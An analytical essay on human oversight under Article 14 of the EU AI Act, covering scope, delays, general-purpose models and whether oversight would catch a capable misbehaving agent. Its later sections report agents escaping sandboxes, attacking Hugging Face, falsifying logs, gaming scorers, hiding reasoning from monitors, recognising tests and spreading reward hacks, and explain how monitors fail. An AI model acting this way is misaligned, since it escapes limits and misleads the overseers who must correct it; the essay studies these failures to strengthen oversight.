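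Defenders of self-assessment reply that a provider signs the declaration of conformity knowing that an inspector may read the file, that a fine could cost far more than a test, and that an injured person may sue. It would also be impractical for notified bodies to examine every hiring tool and credit model in Europe before sale, and they might well use checklists themselves.

Companies face a real threat of lawsuits when their products injure people. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, expressly covers software. A court must presume that a product is defective if the claimant shows that it breaches mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent that kind of damage. The maker of an AI system that reads X-rays therefore has a good reason to find out whether radiologists catch the system's mistakes.

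This threat is much weaker in hiring. The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but discrimination or lost salary alone is not grounds for a claim. The Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. A rejected applicant can still sue the employer under discrimination law, but first has to suspect that something went wrong.

Inspection could make up for this, since an authority can open a file without a complaint, but how well it works will depend on what inspectors ask for. If they accept a manual and a stop button, companies will supply only those. If they ask how many planted errors recruiters caught, and treat a missing answer as a gap in the file, the cheapest way to comply will be to run the test. Authorities could do this without a change in the law, because Article 9 already requires thresholds defined in advance.

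## Which AI systems does the duty cover?

Article 14 applies only to high-risk AI systems, and the Act defines these mostly by what people use them for, not by how capable or independent they are. The ranking software is high-risk because employers use it to choose whom to hire. An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with little supervision, may be far more capable and still fall outside Article 14 if people use it to write code.

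An AI system is high-risk if its intended use appears in Annex III of the Act, or if it performs a safety function in certain products that EU law already regulates. The Act can also apply to providers based outside the EU. An American company that ranks job applicants on a server in Texas has to comply if an employer in Germany uses the results. The Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

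### The uses in Annex III

Annex III names eight areas, but not every AI system in those areas is high-risk, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) points out.

| Area | High-risk uses include | A related use outside the list |
|---|---|---|
| Biometrics | Identifying people at a distance, recognising emotions | Confirming that people are who they say they are |
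| Critical infrastructure | Safety components for electricity, water, gas, heating or road traffic | Forecasting electricity prices |
| Education | Deciding admissions, marking exams, detecting cheating | Explaining homework |
| Employment | Ranking applicants, deciding on promotion or dismissal, monitoring performance | Drafting the text of a job advertisement |
| Essential services | Deciding on benefits, scoring credit, pricing life and health insurance, sorting emergency calls | Detecting financial fraud |
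| Law enforcement | Assessing evidence or the risk that someone will reoffend | Administrative checks by tax authorities |
| Migration and borders | Examining visa and asylum applications | Verifying travel documents |
| Justice and elections | Helping judges interpret facts and law, influencing how people vote | Planning the logistics of a campaign |

Whether Article 14 covers a product depends largely on what the provider says it is for, because the "intended purpose" is the one the provider gives in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. If two companies sold the same text-analysis program, one for ranking job applicants and the other for sorting customer complaints, only the first would have to meet Article 14.

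### Medical devices, lifts and machinery

An AI system is also high-risk if it is a product covered by one of the laws listed in Annex I of the Act, or a safety component of such a product, and the product needs an independent assessment because of risks to health or safety. The laws in Section A of the annex cover medical devices, lifts, toys, pressure equipment and gas appliances, among others.

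Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, AI that serves only convenience or efficiency no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger someone. In a lift, software that shortens waiting times would normally be exempt, but software that detects a person in the doorway would not.

Article 14 does not apply directly to products in Section B, which include cars, aircraft and trains. EU lawmakers are supposed to write matching requirements into each sector's laws. The prototype that brakes a car for pedestrians would therefore come under vehicle law.

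The 2026 amendment moved machinery to Section B as well. Rules reflecting the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including human oversight, must apply under the machinery regulation by 2 August 2028. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers can use those written for the AI Act. The oversight standard could therefore apply to factory robots, although Article 14 itself doesn't.

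The Commission may also limit Article 14 for products in Section A where the older law already protects people at least equally well. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify these cases.

### Systems that only help with a decision

Under Article 6(3), software in one of the eight areas is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it doesn't materially influence the decision. It must also meet at least one of four conditions:

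- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting applications by vacancy.
- It improves work a person has already finished, such as the wording of a recruiter's interview notes.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, such as one recruiter rejecting far more people than colleagues do, without replacing or influencing the original assessment unless a person properly reviews it.
- It prepares for an assessment, for example by translating applications.

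The exception never applies to a system that profiles people. Profiling means automatically using personal data to evaluate someone, for example to predict their performance at work, so a system that scores each applicant is profiling them. The ranking company therefore can't claim the exception by arguing, as many providers will want to, that its product only supports a recruiter who makes the actual decision.

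A tool that condenses each application to five lines is harder to classify. It can considerably influence the decision, even though the provider would call this preparation. If the summary omits a foreign degree, for example, the recruiter may reject the candidate without knowing about the degree. If the tool also lists each applicant's strengths and weaknesses, it is probably profiling them.

Providers make this judgement themselves. They have to document it before the sale and enter the product in the EU's public database, and national authorities can ask for the full assessment. The 2026 amendment removed the provider's short summary of its reasons from the database entry. A trade union could still see which of the four conditions the provider of the summary tool relied on, but not why the provider thought the tool met them. Article 6 also requires the Commission to publish guidelines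 with practical examples, and the amendment did not postpone that duty.

### Why the EU postponed the rules

The requirements for Annex III systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026 but have been postponed by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. Those for regulated products have been postponed by 12 months, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The amending regulation cites as reasons the late standards and member states' delays in setting up the authorities that will enforce the rules.

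Supporters of the delay argue that companies need to know how to comply before they have to. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* lists this among the reasons for it, and the law firm Pinsent Masons describes the delay as time for policymakers to prepare standards, tools and guidelines. Without these materials, the ranking company might spend a year designing an oversight test and then find that the standard requires a different one.

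*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, by the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026), argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendment is mostly cosmetic, so the EU has only gained time. Applicants could make the opposite complaint, because a private committee's missed deadlines helped delay the protection by more than a year, even though Article 14 was meant to bind providers with or without a standard.

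Some delay was reasonable, especially for small providers that can't afford to design their own test. But the EU has now shown that late standards can postpone the law, which gives companies on the committee less reason to hurry. The final text at least fixes the new dates, so the requirements apply in December 2027 even if the oversight standard is still a draft. The Commission originally wanted the rules to start once it confirmed that the standards and other support were ready, with the present dates as the latest possible start.

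The grace period for older products may matter more to applicants than the delay. If a provider puts a system on the market before the new date, the high-risk rules apply only once its design changes significantly. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the amendment clarified that selling a single unit before the deadline extends the grace period to later units of the same type and model.

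The ranking company could therefore sell one copy in November 2027 and keep selling the same design for years without meeting Article 14. Its customers would also be exempt from the duties in Article 26. But software changes often, so how long the exemption lasts will depend largely on whether an authority regards a retrained scoring model as a significant change of design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, so applicants to a city council may get protection that applicants to a private firm lack.

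### Different rules for general-purpose models

Article 14 does not apply to a general-purpose AI model by itself, because the Act treats a model as a component of AI systems. If the ranking company builds its product on another firm's language model, the ranking company is the provider of the high-risk system and must make human oversight possible. The two companies must agree in writing on the information and technical access the ranking company needs for this.

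Neither Article 53 nor Article 55 mentions human oversight. Under Article 53, the model's developer must keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, respect copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers of these models must also test them, including with deliberate attacks, and must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and tampering.

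The Act does address loss of control, however. The Commission counts it, along with cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons, among the large-scale risks that developers of the most advanced models must deal with, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The safety and security chapter of the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that developers can sign to show how they comply, gives the details. The Code describes loss of control as people no longer being able to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

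Human oversight is a small part of that chapter. The Code lists the level of oversight among the factors that affect how risky a model is. It also requires companies to assign responsibility for "risk oversight", one of four management roles described in the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). A director with this role supervises how the company handles risk and may never see a model at work, whereas Article 14 concerns someone who can watch a particular system and stop it.

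This regime is better suited to dangerous AI than Article 14 in one respect, because it makes developers look for loss of control before anyone is harmed. But it leaves them more freedom to decide how to respond. They also have no equivalent of the oversight draft to work from. The Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), and the Code gives no presumption of conformity.

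The duties for models began to apply in August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The unit that would evaluate the models had 36 staff when those powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

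### An office agent that screens applicants

Suppose an employer subscribes to a general-purpose agent that writes emails and organises files, and a personnel manager gives it 400 applications and asks for the best 20. If the agent's provider advertises it for recruitment, the provider has to comply with Article 14, just like the ranking company.

If the provider never intended the agent for hiring, responsibility probably passes to the employer. Under Article 25, anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes over the provider's duties. The employer would then need a conformity assessment, technical documentation and suitable oversight measures for a product it didn't build. Arguably, though, a single typed request doesn't change a product's intended purpose. In that case, neither company has to meet Article 14, even though the applicants face the same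 risk as with the ranking software.

The original provider normally has to help the new one by sharing documentation and known weaknesses and giving access for testing. It is exempt if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its agent into a high-risk system. A sentence in the terms of use could therefore leave the employer responsible for overseeing an agent it can hardly examine. A sensible employer would use a product made for hiring or keep the agent away from job applications.

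Responsibility for enforcement is also split. If one company develops both the model and the agent, the Commission's AI Office generally supervises that company, while a national authority supervises the employer as an ordinary deployer. An applicant who complains about the agent may need both regulators to act.

### A coding agent inside a company

Annex III has no entry for software development. A company can therefore let an agent rewrite its payment system or delete customer records, and Article 14 does not require that anyone be able to stop it. Other laws, such as those on data protection or bank security, may still apply.

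The agent could become high-risk if the company also used it to rate its programmers, since monitoring and evaluating workers' performance is on the list. If the agent wrote a program that keeps an electricity grid stable, Article 14 could apply to the program, but not to the agent.

Lawmakers expected some agents to be high-risk. The 2026 amendment includes "Agentic AI" in a list of technologies that notified bodies use to describe their expertise. But Annex III mostly reflects concern about unfair or dangerous decisions affecting individuals, so an agent that damages the computers of the company using it doesn't fit well, even if the damage is severe.

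### Models that have not left the laboratory

Article 2 of the Act, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's edition of the amended law, contains two exemptions for research. The first covers systems and models that a company or university develops and uses solely for scientific research and development. The second covers research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into service. The second exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the work must still comply with other EU law.

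The duty can cover systems that a company uses only internally. A company also puts a system into service when it supplies the system "for own use in the Union for its intended purpose". If an AI developer in Dublin used an unreleased agent to choose its own new staff, Article 14 would apply once the high-risk rules take effect. The article would not apply if the agent only wrote code for the developer's researchers.

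For models, a recital suggests the duties don't apply to purely internal uses that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. It adds that the relevant duties should always apply to models with systemic risk, but it also excludes models used only for research, development and prototyping before release. Both sides in the current dispute can cite this passage in support.

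*EU AI Act research exemptions under scrutiny* warns that laboratory development is often hard to separate from real-world testing, as are scientific aims from commercial ones. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) argues that academics who publish their work on platforms such as GitHub may be liable under the Act. The exemptions might therefore leave a student who uploads a small program for ranking applicants at greater legal risk than a company that tests a far more powerful agent in private.

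### The EU's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

In the summer of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic left their test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, responded in October that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). The AI Office sent the companies formal requests for information after finding that the documents they had handed over voluntarily were insufficient, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

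As of 6 December 2026, the Commission had not opened a formal investigation. The Next Web's *EU readies OpenAI and Anthropic probes over agent hacks, Bloomberg reports* (2026) says one could begin in December or be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the companies' replies.

In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), the Commission says that developers of advanced models must deal with risks such as loss of control from the start of the main training run until the model's retirement. The companies could argue that the Act doesn't apply to testing before release. But Soares also reports that Brussels has acknowledged OpenAI failed to file a report the Act required about an earlier incident, in May, when its models left a test environment. That reporting duty suggests the Act doesn't exempt all testing.

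Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares there was no clear consensus on the AI Office's powers over unreleased models, because the Act is a product law focused on when a product reaches the market. Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiations on the Act, believes the Office has the powers it needs but lacks political backing, resources and expertise.

The Commission's case seems strongest for models that a company has released or later releases, because the company has to show that it managed the risks throughout development. It is weaker for a model that never goes on sale. The exception for real-world testing may not help much, because the Act uses that term for planned, temporary trials of a system's intended purpose, and an escape is unplanned and isn't what the system is meant to do.

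Even if the Commission wins this argument, it would be enforcing the duties on systemic risk, not Article 14. It could penalise a company for failing to foresee an escape, but could not use Article 14 to require a trained person with a stop button to watch the next test. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggested to Soares that regulators clarify which safeguards they can require, possibly including limits on internet access until a company has fixed its safety problems. He also warned that restricting a model's sale may achieve little if the company can say it has shut that model down and is using another.

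## Would this oversight catch a capable system that misbehaves?

Oversight that fully complied with Article 14 would probably catch many of the mistakes a capable system makes openly. It would be much less reliable against a system that hides what it is doing, and a person could hardly keep up with hundreds of AI agents acting together. In those cases, most of the protection would have to come from technical limits and automated monitors.

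Suppose the ranking company replaces its scoring software with an AI agent that reads applications, writes to candidates and referees, and arranges interviews. The company sells it for recruitment, so Article 14 applies. Assume everyone has done what the law requires. The recruiters have training, time and authority, the agent alerts them to doubtful cases, someone reviews a sample of its decisions each month, and the stop button worked when the company tested it.

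### Four kinds of misbehaviour

An *open error* is a mistake that the system does not hide. For example, the recruitment agent misclassifies a foreign degree as a school certificate, rejects the candidate and records that reason. A recruiter who opens the file can see what went wrong, though some won't notice because of automation bias.

A system *games its measure* when it scores well without doing what the score is supposed to measure. If the employer judges the agent by how often recruiters accept its shortlists, the agent might pick people who resemble those the recruiters invited before. The acceptance rate would rise, and the employer would conclude that the agent had improved.

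The system may also *act against its instructions and hide it*. For example, the employer has told the agent not to contact a candidate's current employer without permission. The agent does so anyway, because the answer helps it fill the vacancy, and records only that it checked the references.

Finally, *many agents may act together quickly*. A recruitment agency runs 300 copies of the agent, which share their notes. One copy starts emailing candidates' current employers, the others adopt the method, and within an hour they have sent 2,000 emails.

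None of this requires malice or anything like a human motive. Training that rewards a system for completing tasks can be enough.

### Six steps to a catch

For the oversight to stop the agent from writing to present employers, six things have to go right:

1. The provider foresaw that the agent might do this.
2. The agent's behaviour leaves a visible sign.
3. The sign triggers an alert.
4. A recruiter recognises what the alert means.
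5. There is still time to prevent the harm.
6. The stop works.

The figures in the next three paragraphs are invented. If each step succeeds 90% of the time and the steps are independent, all six succeed 53% of the time (0.9⁶). The employer would miss nearly half the cases even though each part of its oversight was quite good. Perfecting the stop button alone would raise the success rate only to 59%. To catch 90% of cases, each step would have to succeed about 98.3% of the time.

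In practice the steps are rarely independent. With the same 90% success rate for each step, the overall rate could be as high as 90%, if all the failures occur in the same cases, or as low as 40%, if they never coincide. A provider that tests each step separately therefore learns rather little about how well the whole process works. It would do better to have a test version of the agent break a rule and measure how long it takes before somebody stops it.

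A small random sample can easily miss rare harmful decisions. Suppose ten of the agent's decisions are harmful and recruiters review a random 2% of all decisions. They have an 18% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰) of seeing at least one of the ten. If they recognise only half of the harmful decisions they see, their chance of catching at least one falls to about 10%, and they would have to review about 41% of the agent's decisions to raise it to 90%. Sampling works much better for common problems. If 200 decisions were harmful instead of ten, the same recruiters would have an 87% chance of catching at least one with a 2% sample.

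### When the system affects the signs

These calculations assume that a harmful decision looks the same whether or not anyone is checking. That is true of a worn brake pad, but a capable AI system can affect what its reviewers see. If the agent's tidy records mean that recruiters recognise only one in 20 of the harmful decisions they review, instead of half, their chance of finding any of the ten drops from about 10% to 1%, even though the sample is just as random and the recruiters are just as diligent.

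Training can produce this effect by accident. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers check that text for signs of misbehaviour. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, which would have looked like an improvement to anyone counting only those. But the share it took without mentioning them more than tripled, from 11.2% to 36.4%.

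Google uses this example to explain why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The ranking company could easily make the same mistake by training its agent on recruiters' complaints about the agent's explanations. The complaints might then stop without the agent's decisions getting any better.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, studies how easily people can tell what an AI system is doing from its actions, outputs and other evidence. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) calls this monitorability. Based on tests of new models before release, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties monitorability depends on are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

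One of these properties is that models need to write down their reasoning to solve hard problems. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, and did so without writing any working, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests. The previous best among the tested models was problems that would take about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving out of their reasoning whatever researchers told them to omit, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The tests do not measure how often models do this without being told to.

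In another AISI test, a model tried to escape a simulated sandbox, an isolated computing environment, while a monitor watched its actions but not its reasoning. In the most weakly protected version, 45% of the attempts that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without an alert, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Mythos refused in 64% of all rounds, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all rounds. AISI used a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, so the result is a warning about monitors that see only actions rather than an estimate of how a product on sale would behave.

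*Loss of Oversight*, an AISI report from May 2026 by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, had predicted this kind of erosion, drawing partly on 25 interviews with experts. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from OpenAI, is more reassuring. It found that most leading models are "fairly, but not perfectly, monitorable" and that longer reasoning is generally easier to monitor. It also found that reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn a reward, did not materially reduce monitorability. Google's accident suggests that the effect of reinforcement learning depends on exactly what the developer rewards.

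Tests that plant errors for recruiters to find have a similar weakness, because the errors aren't disguised to look correct. A 75% catch rate in such a trial is some evidence of how often recruiters notice undisguised errors, but very little evidence of how often they would notice violations that a system hides.

A system may also behave differently when it recognises a test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended. Considering the possibility need not change what a model does, but Anthropic reports that in 43% of its automated audits of the model, internal signs of test awareness were connected to a concrete choice the model made. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, posted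 on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour. Without such an estimate, a buyer can't tell whether good test results overstate how well the model behaves outside tests.

### The OpenAI agents and Hugging Face

The best-documented failure of oversight so far is the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. In July 2026, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents tasks from ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skills, and intended each agent to work alone. About 1,200 of them found an unauthorised way to communicate, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. Article 14 probably does not cover such tests before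 release, but the case is still relevant because OpenAI had far more expertise than an ordinary employer.

OpenAI had foreseen part of the danger. It had tested the sandbox and was already monitoring the written reasoning of many models in training. But the company acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that those monitors did not run on the tests in question. It also had not planned for what agents would do with tasks they could not solve. No OpenAI model had ever correctly answered 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another.

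The agents left plenty of signs, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. In late May, an OpenAI team had noticed agents communicating and using the internet without permission, but the leaders who dealt with an outage in early July did not realise how significant this was. They fixed the weaknesses they knew about and let the tests resume. By 8 July, the agents had set up a new channel.

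The alert that led to the discovery came on 19 July, eight days after the agents first got into Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack publicly by then. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

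An earlier alert would have left some time, but not much. On 11 July, the agents went from reading data on a Hugging Face server to running their own commands there in less than 12 hours. A person could not have kept up with their conversation. In the first three hours, 53 agents posted 1,188 messages, and someone spending 45 seconds on each would need nearly 15 hours to read them all.

OpenAI was also late to stop the tests. Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July, but OpenAI didn't begin stopping the tests until 19 July. That same day, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own computing clusters. A stop command is of little use if the system controls the computers that must carry it out.

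The incident combined several kinds of misbehaviour. The agents were mainly trying to learn how the benchmark's automated scorer worked so that they could deceive it. They expected it to check whether they had solved the tasks in the permitted way, but OpenAI wasn't running that check, so the effort could not have improved their results. About 7% of the records METR examined contained false entries created by agents. All the falsifications METR found were small trials. The reasoning it saw was about fooling the scorer rather than people, though false logs can mislead human readers too.

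The investigators also had trouble understanding what had happened. Three of them spent six days at OpenAI analysing about 1,300 records, most of them extremely long, using roughly $400,000 worth of AI computing. The AI agents that did most of the reading made errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were supposed to assess. METR could not rule out that some of the analysis was deliberately misleading. A recruiter with one afternoon to review a monthly sample would find it much harder to work out what a system had done.

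Even someone who reads the right passage may draw the wrong conclusion. In a separate incident in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted a cyberattack on real people who had nothing to do with the AISI test it was taking. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations of the situation in which the model frequently reasoned that its targets were part of the test, and gave invalid justifications for this. An overseer who read such a justification quickly might well find it plausible.

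OpenAI estimates that its present monitoring system would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the breach. That estimate deserves caution, because OpenAI already knew about this incident when it improved the monitoring techniques used in its review, and the next incident may look different. For the most severe alerts, staff are now expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This is a good rule because it makes stopping the default when people are unsure. METR did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, since that was outside the agreed scope of its work.

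### Cheating that spreads between agents

Suppose a recruiter catches one of the agency's 300 agents breaking a rule and rejects its work. Rejection alone may not stop the other agents from copying the violation, according to *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), which reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents.

Vaid gave agents programming tasks with a faulty test that they could pass only by cheating, which their instructions forbade. In one experiment, 7% of the agents working alone cheated, compared with 94% of those who could see a teammate's earlier cheat that the system had accepted. In another experiment, an AI reviewer checked the work and approved only one of 172 cheats. Even so, 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat, nearly always labelled "rejected", also cheated.

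The reviewer did an excellent job by the usual standards, but the rejected work stayed where other agents could read it. When the recruitment agency rejects a forbidden method, it should probably also remove it from the agents' shared notes and keep a copy that only people can open. Vaid did not test this remedy, but agents with an empty record rarely cheated unless their instructions emphasised that passing the tests was enough.

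Early warnings reduced cheating. In networks of 256 agents, 30% cheated three rounds after the first cheat when the honest agents stayed silent, compared with 12% when they posted warnings. But in smaller teams where the system had already accepted a cheat, 82% still cheated after a warning. The best time for a recruiter to step in is therefore before the software marks the first forbidden action as a success.

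These results may not carry over to hiring. The experiments used only programming tasks with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. In the large networks, the cheating did not continue when the agents moved to a second problem. The models also differed greatly. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

### The draft's three categories

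The table applies the oversight draft's three categories of measure to the recruitment agent, assuming a sensible version of each.

| Misbehaviour | Retrospective review | Alert-triggered intervention | Continuous monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open error | Finds frequent errors, often after the job has gone | Works if the agent treats the case as doubtful | Shows patterns, but rarely a single mistake |
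| Gaming the measure | Works if reviewers judge the candidates afresh | Fails if the alert depends on the same measure | May show a suspiciously sudden improvement |
| Hidden violation | Needs records the agent can't alter | Needs an alert from outside the agent | Shows little if people see only the agent's own reports |
| Many agents at speed | Explains the damage afterwards | Works if the alert pauses the agents automatically | Is too fast for a person without automated help |

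Retrospective review can expose an agent that games its performance measure, but only if the reviewers judge it by a different measure. If the agent is measured by how well its shortlist matches recruiters' earlier choices, the shortlist will look excellent to recruiters who compare it with those choices. They would learn more by rating some of the rejected applications without knowing what the agent had decided.

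For hidden violations, the source of the evidence matters more than the category of oversight. The agent writes "references checked" in its summary, but the employer's mail server has a copy of the message to the candidate's boss. Comparing the two each month could reveal the violation, and so could an automatic alert whenever the agent writes to an address the candidate did not supply. A recruiter who watched the agent's progress on a screen all day would not see the violation.

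When many agents act together, it would be safer to hold their emails and then ask a recruiter whether to release them, as with the ranking software's rejections. Under an ordinary alert, the agents carry on until the recruiter intervenes. At 2,000 emails an hour, they would send about 170 in the five minutes the recruiter might need to open and understand the alert.

### Limits, logs and automated monitors

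A defender of the Act could fairly object that Article 14 was never meant to do all this alone. Some of the best protections don't require anyone to recognise a warning in time. If the recruitment agent can write only to addresses that candidates have supplied for the purpose, it can't decide on its own to email their current employers. Recital 73 mentions such constraints.

Technical limits also make up for weak oversight. Suppose, again with invented figures, that they block 95% of harmful actions and the six steps catch 53% of the rest. Fewer than 3% then get through, compared with 47% under human oversight alone. This assumes that the two protections fail independently, but a system able to break out of its limits may also be better than average at avoiding notice. OpenAI's agents found previously unknown weaknesses in their sandbox, which was a limit of this kind. A provider therefore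 has to keep testing the limits, preferably with someone trying hard to break them.

Narrow tasks help as well. The OpenAI agents had huge computing budgets, some ran for days, and many faced a task that may have had no solution. An agent that has ten minutes to arrange an interview, and is allowed to report failure, has less opportunity and probably less tendency to look for forbidden methods. OpenAI also found that a model's tendency to compromise the company's infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software used in the public product. Laboratory tests with reduced safeguards may therefore overstate the danger of a finished product.

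AISI chose a similar combination after its own agents acted against real people during a test. It paused its riskiest cyber tests, restricted internet access, added real-time monitoring and reconsidered how it designs the tests, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It then resumed most of its testing. Of these changes, only the real-time monitoring involves watching the system.

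Investigators can use logs to reconstruct what happened, as METR did in considerable detail, and automated monitors can read them. For both purposes, the agent should have no access to where the employer stores the logs. The ranking company could write every email and every change to an application into a separate system that accepts new entries but doesn't allow anyone to edit the old ones.

Automated monitors are the only realistic way to follow hundreds of agents, and AISI still considers monitoring useful despite the trend. In its sandbox tests, the monitor caught almost all the escapes that required the most complex actions. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that giving a weaker monitor more computing time helps it check a stronger agent. It also found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can be about as capable as a large one and easier to monitor, though it costs more to run.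 The ranking company could let its customers choose between the two.

But even with monitors, oversight is still limited by how much people can check. In another invented example, the agency's agents take 100,000 actions a day, ten of which are harmful. A monitor flags nine of the harmful actions and 1% of the harmless ones. That makes about 1,000 false alerts, roughly twice what one recruiter could check in a shift in the earlier overload example. The remedies from that example are available here too, and the agency could also let the software pause doubtful actions by itself.

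The Act's other requirements support some of these measures. Article 9 requires providers to identify and reduce foreseeable risks. Several companies have reported agents breaking rules to finish their work, so that risk could well count as foreseeable. Article 12 requires automatic logging. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be robust, which includes resilience to errors that arise when they interact with other systems. This could apply to agents that copy one another's mistakes.

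The cybersecurity part of Article 15 fits a misbehaving system less well. It requires a system to be resilient against unauthorised third parties who try to alter its use or outputs. The recruitment agent must therefore withstand an applicant who hides instructions in a CV. If the agent breaks into a candidate's email account, the agent is the attacker, and the provider's duty to prevent this comes more from risk management than from the cybersecurity rule.

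### Rules for the model's own conduct

Articles 14 and 26 cover the product's design and the people who oversee it, but not how the model should behave when a rule prevents it from finishing a task. Some developers have begun to write rules for that behavior.

In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its models. The code ranks human control above capability, autonomy and completing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). A model must accept being shut down and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and a revised version is supposed to guide its development from 2027.

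The rule about failing addresses the cause of much of the trouble at OpenAI, where agents kept looking for ways to pass tests they could not solve. OpenAI is now training its models to report a broken task or stop safely. Vaid's results suggest that such training could make a large difference. Claude Opus 5.5 copied accepted cheats less often than models that nearly always did so, although it had the same instructions and saw the same kind of cheats. Vaid thinks differences in training may partly explain this. Some agents on the unauthorised channel at OpenAI also refused to take part in the attack.

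Rules of conduct are least useful for open errors, because a model that misreads a foreign degree isn't breaking any rule it could have followed. With hidden violations, the difficulty is proving that a model will follow the rules. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 frequently went ahead with attacks that it said, when asked directly, would harm real people. A model's ability to recite a code of conduct is therefore poor evidence that it will follow the code. Google has somewhat better evidence, because it tested what its model did. Dragan and Popa report that Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it to do so, although in rare cases it tried to game its grading during training.

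The ranking company could test the agent's conduct in the same way. It could have recruiters stop the agent 200 times, often just before it completes a task, and check whether it sends any more emails. If the agent stopped every time, its true failure rate would very probably be below 1.5%, provided it behaves the same way outside tests. Nobody can be sure of that, so the stop button should both send the model a request to stop and make the employer's systems block the agent's account. The block works even if the model hasn't learned to accept being shut down.
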